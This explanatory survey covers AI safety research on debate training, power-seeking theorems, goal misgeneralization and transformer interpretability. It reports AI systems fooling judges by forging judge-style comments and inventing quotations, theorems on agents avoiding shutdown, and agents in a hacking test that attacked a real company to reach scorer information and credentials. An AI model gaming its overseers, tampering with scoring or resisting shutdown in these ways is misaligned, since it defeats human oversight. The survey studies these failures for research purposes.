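The judges were scored by macro-F1 because plain accuracy overrates a judge that approves every solution. If 70% of solutions are right, that judge is 70% accurate. F1 is calculated separately for each verdict and combines how often that verdict is right with the share of relevant cases it catches. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41.

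| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
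| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by between 7 and 16 points. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions less often once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% under debate, where it summarized the critic's opinion instead.

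Whether debate helped depended on how far the critic outperformed the judge. It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both parts of it failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of one part alone would spoil a debate. The debater and judge also always came from the same family of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, describes the condition as a threshold that the judge's own ability has to reach. If that is right, debate can extend what a competent judge is able to evaluate, but it can't make up for a judge's inability to check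 an argument.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. In training, approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the theory, in which each extra round lets a limited judge settle harder questions, up to those in PSPACE. But the theory concerns problems that a debate breaks into smaller and smaller parts, and these debates were too short to break problems down very far.

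### Flaws that neither debater can find

In a longer argument, a debater can hide a mistake in the chain of reasoning, which was impossible in the pixel game because it had no such chain. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's error, but in a real argument he may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

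Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and checking a step takes a lot of work. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge finds that the step is sound and rules for Alice, even if she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about an argument with 1,000 sound steps.

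Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover can dispute a probability, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. For an argument with 1,000 steps and one suspected error, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

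The protocol is meant to let an honest debater win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. Its guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion much. The chain of 1,000 steps isn't stable, even if every step is sound. An honest prover would have to find a more stable argument, and there may not be one for every true claim. The experiments with language models described here use simpler protocols, so they don't test this guarantee.

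### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Training puts much more pressure on a judge than a single debate does, because debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method on a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using competition-style mathematics problems.

The same model plays both sides, solving a problem as Alice and criticizing her solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The judge stays fixed during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

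For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, which is ordinary RLAIF, and with rewards from the answer key instead of the judge. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is less certain than it appears from the statistics, because it comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

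The results after the peak seem more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, as happens when a learned reward is over-optimized. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the right answers for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

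When nobody opposed her, Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. Late in training with Bob, Alice did not impersonate him or the judge, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

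### Critics that fool the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The drawback of the limit is that explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words.

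Instructions did not keep Bob honest. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, but by late in training he rarely conceded anything and behaved just as he did when prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. His reward, which rose whenever Alice's fell, outweighed the instruction.

Wells and colleagues, whose concurrent experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss, ran into the same problem. They trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The proposers became more accurate, but the critics learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the starting model, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

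Alice improves even while Bob misleads the judge, because reinforcement learning compares her attempts with one another. If Bob's misleading arguments lower her reward from 0.9 to 0.5 for a right answer and from 0.6 to 0.2 for a wrong one, the right answer still earns 0.3 more. Training stops favoring right answers when Bob misleads the judge so well that right and wrong answers earn the same.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept in principle that one debater, Bob, may be dishonest. They plan to keep only the first answer from the other debater, Alice, when the model is in use, and they compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as he can regardless of the facts. This goal is narrower than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both debaters. It is still useful if people will rely only on Alice's answers.

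Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026 a team at Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of a few dozen answers is much weaker optimization than a long training run, which gives Alice time to learn how to get past a fixed critic.

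The evidence on rebuttals is similarly mixed. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues found that letting one debater, Alice, reply to the other, Bob, gave no benefit with their normal judge. It did help when they prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. With a rebuttal, this restricted judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without one. But the debaters did not become more honest, and Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

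Another test bears on obfuscated arguments, though it wasn't designed to study them. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the answer key. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore recognize a wrong answer without being able to persuade a weaker judge that it is wrong. In this case the obstacle may have been a judge that was inconsistent or hard to sway, rather than a hidden flaw.

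### People as judges

The 2018 proposal had a human judge, but the training experiments used AI judges because people are too slow. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

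People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and did not change significantly in the consultancy group (51.3% to 48.8%). The result is encouraging but modest. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only 9 points ahead of the consultancy group. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected by chance with two options.

Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Confidence alone was informative, since 75% of people who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right, but only about 28% of judgments met that standard.

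The AI judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These rows don't compare people and machines fairly, because most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Debate could therefore add little, and a persuasive liar had more correct answers to overturn. For this reason, Carro and colleagues also gave the models mistaken beliefs in their instructions. With a mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The effect of debate depended heavily on the judge,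 which fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only some judges.

Discussion among AI judges could also lead them to abandon correct answers. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

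These results are in some tension with the training experiment, where a weak AI judge was good enough, but the judge's task differs between the two. Carro and colleagues measure whether a debate corrects a judge's mistaken belief. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge only has to favor right answers over wrong ones on average, while Alice is learning to exploit it. An AI judge could do that even if debates didn't reliably correct its mistaken beliefs.

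### Questions without an answer key

All of these accuracy figures come from questions with known answers, which are needed to score the judge. But developers most need debate for tasks without an answer key, such as judging a research plan or a long report. Kenton and colleagues note that in such tasks, a plausible argument may be harder to distinguish from a sound one than it is in mathematics.

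Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed answers. They first asked each model the same question several times, in different words, to find out which side it consistently took. The models were more persuasive when they defended that side. This partly supports the idea that lying is harder, if lying means arguing against one's own belief. But a debater's belief can be wrong, and being more persuasive then helps it mislead the judge. Moreover, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as better.

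When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, much as moving last helped the liar in the digit game. Models that were given a description of the judge and could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge would favor, even if it went against their own view. Training that rewards winning could strengthen this habit where no fact contradicts the favored side.

The best-supported part of the 2018 claim is that an opponent can make a judge harder to exploit. This worked in Kenton and colleagues' experiment on a large network, but only with word limits that the theory doesn't mention. The broader claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie has not held up as a general rule, since critics won with bluster and invented quotations until researchers restrained them. Whether it holds depends on the judge, the question and the rules, as Irving and colleagues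 expected when they proposed testing it case by case.

It is also unknown whether debate works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. The judges in these experiments were only somewhat weaker than the debaters, and the AI judges resembled the debaters in design and training. A person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in ways that a slightly smaller model does not. The theory requires both debaters to try to win, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models reach that point.

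## Theorems about optimal policies and the networks that training produces, 2019 to 2026

The theory of debate assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. The shutdown arguments make a similar assumption about a utility maximizer, and they cover one goal at a time. Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP, studied many goals together. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most goals would lead an optimal agent to avoid being switched off.

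### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Suppose an agent can go to any one of four states and will then stay there forever. In one state it is shut down, and in the other three it is still running, in the kitchen, the office or the garden. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. Staying on is more likely to be optimal because three of the four states keep the agent running, even if the agent has no built-in preference for survival.

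The theorem doesn't require reward functions to be drawn at random. A reward function might give 10 for shutdown, 7 for the kitchen, 3 for the office and 0 for the garden. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and another state gets it in 18. The count is the same for any four different numbers, so "most reward functions" means most of the reshuffled versions of any given reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick from these versions at random, but they think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

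They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn from state s under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A hallway leading to all three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. AUP penalizes changes in a similar quantity, measured with a few auxiliary rewards.

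In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor turning away, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem covers optimal policies in a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can fully observe. Three other conditions also affect whether it applies to real systems.

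- *The agent has to care about the distant future.* The shutdown result is for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time. At γ = 0, if the choice is between shutdown and the hallway, each is best for half of the reward functions. The myopia that MONA uses against reward hacking would also remove this incentive.
- *The environment has to be symmetric.* The options that remain open if the agent stays on must include a copy of the options that shutdown leaves. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this match.
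- *Somebody has to decide what counts as a state.* If a model had three different shutdown states and one running state, the same counting would favor shutdown for three-quarters of reward functions. It is reasonable to assume that a running system has more possible futures than a stopped one, but this is an assumption about the world that goes into the proof.

Even when these conditions hold, the result is less dramatic than its title suggests. It applies to any single state where an agent could stay forever, so it also implies that a robot will tend not to idle permanently in one particular spot in a room. Shutdown differs from idling because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it.

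*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations an agent's options can't be usefully ranked by power, so a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. According to the paper, the tendency is likely to be more predictive when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Decision procedures that fall short of optimal

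Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement. They consider any procedure that takes an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can turn a decision for one outcome into a decision for another.

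In a small version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to them in six ways. An agent that maximizes utility dies under two of these assignments and eats fruit under four. The general theorem does not require maximizing. It says that if each setting that leads to death, such as an assignment of utilities, can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, with no overlaps, then the settings for survival outnumber those for death by at least n to 1. The condition fails for a procedure that always chooses death, but holds for one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1.

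Reinforcement learning can be a retargetable procedure that takes a reward function and produces a trained network. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable. This is plausible, since developers want methods they can apply to many tasks.

The theorem's greater generality makes it less informative about agents. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable, because it lands on one of the two fruits two-thirds of the time, but few people would say it seeks power. To apply the theorem to a language model's response to shutdown, somebody would have to show that rearranging the training rewards rearranges what the model does in that situation, and nobody can infer this directly from the training algorithm.

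### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner himself became one of the main critics of treating a reward function as a trained agent's goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and steering toward it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behavior. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened any computations about getting the button pressed.

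One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select for agents that want reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for agents that want something else that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mainly want other things.

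Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward. But these proofs require the agent to try every action at least once. An agent that did so in the real world would quickly destroy itself, so capable agents won't explore that way.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. In a 2023 note, he restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Developers do train language models with policy gradients, but Turner acknowledges in the essay that he had not analyzed the effect of pre-training the network first. If a pre-trained model thinks about its grader before giving a successful answer, training can strengthen that thought too. Turner accepts that reward-seeking can arise this way, though he doesn't expect it to dominate. By contrast, Gwern Branwen holds that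 reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, a view cited in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted for alignment researchers.

Reward hacking doesn't settle this dispute, because a model that prints a test's expected outputs may have reward as its goal or may have learned only to pass tests.

The essay challenges the inference from the reward function a developer writes to the goal a network ends up with. It doesn't refute the idea that AI systems will seek power, and relies on a version of it. Turner argues that a robot that cares about trash would avoid pressing the button, because pressing it might change the robot's values, and it would then put away less trash. A footnote quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, as saying that the robot would probably want control of the button to protect its values.

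### Why coherence doesn't supply the missing goal

Another argument that training might produce a maximizer does not involve the reward function. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with and three pennies less. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over gambles avoid such cycles, and meet a few other conditions, acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. One might then expect training to remove wasteful inconsistencies and leave a maximizer.

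But the theorem assumes an agent whose preferences already meet the conditions. It doesn't cover gradient descent, and training may stop long before it removes every inconsistency. One condition is that the agent can compare any two options, and Thornley's shutdown proposal involves training agents to violate it.

The conclusion that a system maximizes utility is also weak. Rohin Shah, who co-authored the power-seeking theorem, argued in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function if that function can depend on everything the agent does. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. Calling a system a utility maximizer therefore doesn't imply that it would resist shutdown. The power-seeking theorem avoids this problem by allowing rewards only for states, so applying it requires assuming that the system has goals about the state of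 the world.

### How training could produce goals anyway

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that a trained agent's goal may differ from its reward function. They assume only that the goal fits the rewards the agent received in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or stay on.

If training never included the shutdown state or a second state that the agent could occupy indefinitely, the training rewards don't determine the value of either state, so many goals fit those rewards equally well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward received at every step is worth 100 times as much as the same reward received once.

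| One-time value of shutdown | Value per step of the other state | Total for staying on | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1 | Shuts down |
| 0.01 | 5 | 500 | Stays on |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | Stays on |
| 0.1 | 5 | 500 | Stays on |

Swapping the values in the first row gives a goal that favors staying on, but swapping them in the third row doesn't give one that favors shutdown. More of the compatible goals in this example therefore favor staying on. The signs of the values also matter, because an agent that receives a negative reward at every step has a reason to shut down.

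This repairs one gap in the older theorem by allowing that a network trained on the right reward may still learn the wrong goal. But it still assumes that the network has a goal, and concluding that shutdown avoidance is likely also requires assuming that training doesn't favor goals that accept shutdown. Training might well favor such goals in a language model trained on millions of descriptions of obedient machines.

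Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how training could entrench a bad goal. They argue that systems with roughly human-level general abilities will probably learn goals that apply across many situations. A system with a bad goal could behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would then earn a high reward, and training would reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. This could happen only if the system understood its own training, and the agents in the original toy models did not.

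A simpler experiment shows that a network can learn something goal-like that its developers did not reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game with automatically generated levels full of obstacles. They rewarded the agents for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong thing.

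Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common, but developers can use this remedy only if they know which two goals the training levels don't distinguish. The experiment also supports Turner's point, because the agents didn't pursue the coin even though it was their only source of reward. It is harder to tell whether they had a goal in any deeper sense, since a rule like "keep moving right and jump over things" would explain the same behavior.

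### Do language models have utility functions?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that large language models have increasingly coherent preferences, which a utility function describes well. They showed the models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes and asked which of the two they preferred, varying the order of the options. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

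P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the language model picks the first outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The rate of circular preferences, like the one that makes an agent lose its pennies, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, these models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

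This is more structure than random answers would produce, but much less than the maximizer in the theorems would show. At near 60%, the utilities leave many choices unexplained, and naming a preferred outcome is different from working to bring it about. A model could also learn consistent rankings from its training text, where people often agree that more money is better than less.

The answers may not be stable either. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that small changes in how researchers present such questions can change the preferences that language models express. Forcing a choice between two options makes this worse, because a model with no preference still has to pick one, and a slight bias in its answers then looks like a value. The fitted utilities seem useful for summarizing how a model answers one kind of question, but they are much weaker evidence about what it will do as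 an agent.

### Measuring effort toward a goal

Researchers can also measure whether a model uses the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities from subtasks, predicts how well it could do on a task that combines them, and compares that prediction with its actual performance. For example, a model might measure blocks carefully when that is all it has to do, but carelessly when it also has to build a tower from them. The shortfall counts as a lack of goal-directedness, since the model has shown that it can measure well.

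Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and are now old, were not fully goal-directed by this standard. Because the researchers assigned the goals, a low score doesn't rule out that a model pursues some other goal, and a high score doesn't show that it has a lasting one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) casts doubt on whether there is an objective fact to measure, but it leaves room for the practical question of whether assuming a goal helps predict what a system does next.

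### Agents that reason about their scorer

In the debate experiments, Alice's forged comments showed that training can produce behavior aimed at a judge, though Alice might have learned it by trial and error, without reasoning about judges. More recent agents reason about how they will be scored. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists "unwanted metagaming" among the deceptive behaviors in its chart of incidents. Metagaming means reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of just doing the task.

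The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) classified the reasons that 100 of these agents gave in their written reasoning, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
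| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunity arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them. AI agents assigned these labels using a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The test also made the scorer unusually important. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be hacked in the required way, so an agent assigned one of these targets could pass only by fooling the scorer.

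These agents fit neither simple picture. They knew a lot about scoring and planned around it, which went far beyond the trash robot's learned habits. One considered tampering with the scoring process, estimated that the risk of failing its task outweighed the benefit, and removed the script it had prepared. But others took part in experiments likely to ruin their own scores, because the results might help the group. An agent that cared only about its own reward would not do that, except perhaps when it believed it had already failed, as some of these agents believed.

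The agents' interest in credentials is poor evidence for the theorem, although one would expect it from the idea of power-seeking, since access is useful for many purposes. The agents all had similar tasks for which credentials were useful, and this is enough to explain the interest without any claim about most possible goals. METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior, and OpenAI withheld some details about the main model's training.

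### Which earlier results depend on a maximizer

The toy results so far differ in how much they assume about the agent, so their applicability to real AI systems would rise or fall by different amounts if training made those systems more goal-directed.

| Toy result | What it requires | If systems become more goal-directed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | An agent that maximizes a utility function its designers wrote | The problem returns, but the cure still needs a function that designers can edit |
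| Off-switch game and CIRL | A maximizer that is uncertain about what people want and learns from them | Deference follows only if the system also has this uncertainty |
| Judging plans by the current reward function | A planner that applies an explicit reward function | The cure applies only to systems built this way |
| Safe interruptibility | An update rule that ignores interruptions, and enough exploration | The rule still works, but can't stop a system from planning around interruptions it knows about |
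| Decoupled approval and MONA | Rewards that keep each action from profiting from its own tampering or later results | Training still adds no incentive to tamper, but may not remove a goal the system already has |
| Learning from human comparisons | Gradient descent and people who can judge the results | Training can't distinguish good goals from good behavior under supervision |

A system could resist shutdown without an explicit utility function if it pursued some outcome strongly enough. More goal-directed training would therefore make the 2015 argument for worrying about shutdown more relevant, but it would not by itself provide the editable utility function or the particular kind of uncertainty that the toy-model solutions need.

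The results that depend only on a learning rule are easier to use now, because developers choose the rule and can check what it rewards. These results limit what a model learns from reinforcement learning, but not what it does with knowledge or goals it acquired another way.

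## Small transformers understood in full, 2021 to 2026

Good behavior under supervision doesn't prove that a model has good goals, so some researchers try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Nobody can do this completely for a network with billions of weights, so researchers also study tiny networks, where they can test an explanation on every possible input.

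Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, then adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's vector. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. At the end, the network turns the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

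### Induction heads

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic reverse-engineered transformers that had only one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if the text so far is "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and each word is one token, the heads raise the probability that the next token is "Dursley".

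1. A head in the first layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Dursley" now shows that it came after "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer gives most weight to tokens that came after an earlier "Mrs". This leads it to "Dursley", and it raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The researchers called the second head an induction head. It works on random tokens too, so it doesn't depend on "Mrs Dursley" appearing in the training data. One-layer models don't develop induction heads, because the second step needs the result of the first.

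Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. As one would expect from such heads, the models also got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

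Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They modified one-layer models so that heads could use the preceding token directly, and these models then developed in-context learning. They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning turned out to depend on induction heads. They had no removal experiments for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion weights. They rated their own evidence as follows:

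| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### What induction heads do in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They tested the models on few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows ten solved examples of a task and the model has to solve an eleventh. They compared the effect of removing induction heads with that of removing function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate.

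In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did hardly more damage than removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage. The two papers' results differ largely because they measure different things. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though less so as size increased.

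Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a model with a billion weights while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and was much worse at repeating random sequences. But it still learned tasks where copying doesn't help, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". On 34 such tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples, it averaged 22.1%, and a normally trained model averaged 15.1%. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

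Induction heads remain important for copying itself. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced the models' accuracy at predicting artificial token sequences to chance. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that models without their token-copying heads paraphrase text they would otherwise repeat word for word. They also describe a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words and handles tasks such as translation.

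Induction heads exist in larger models, but they explain less of those models' in-context learning than results from the smallest models suggested. Even for copying, a single head is only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but removing the strongest one had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage.

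### Addition on a circle

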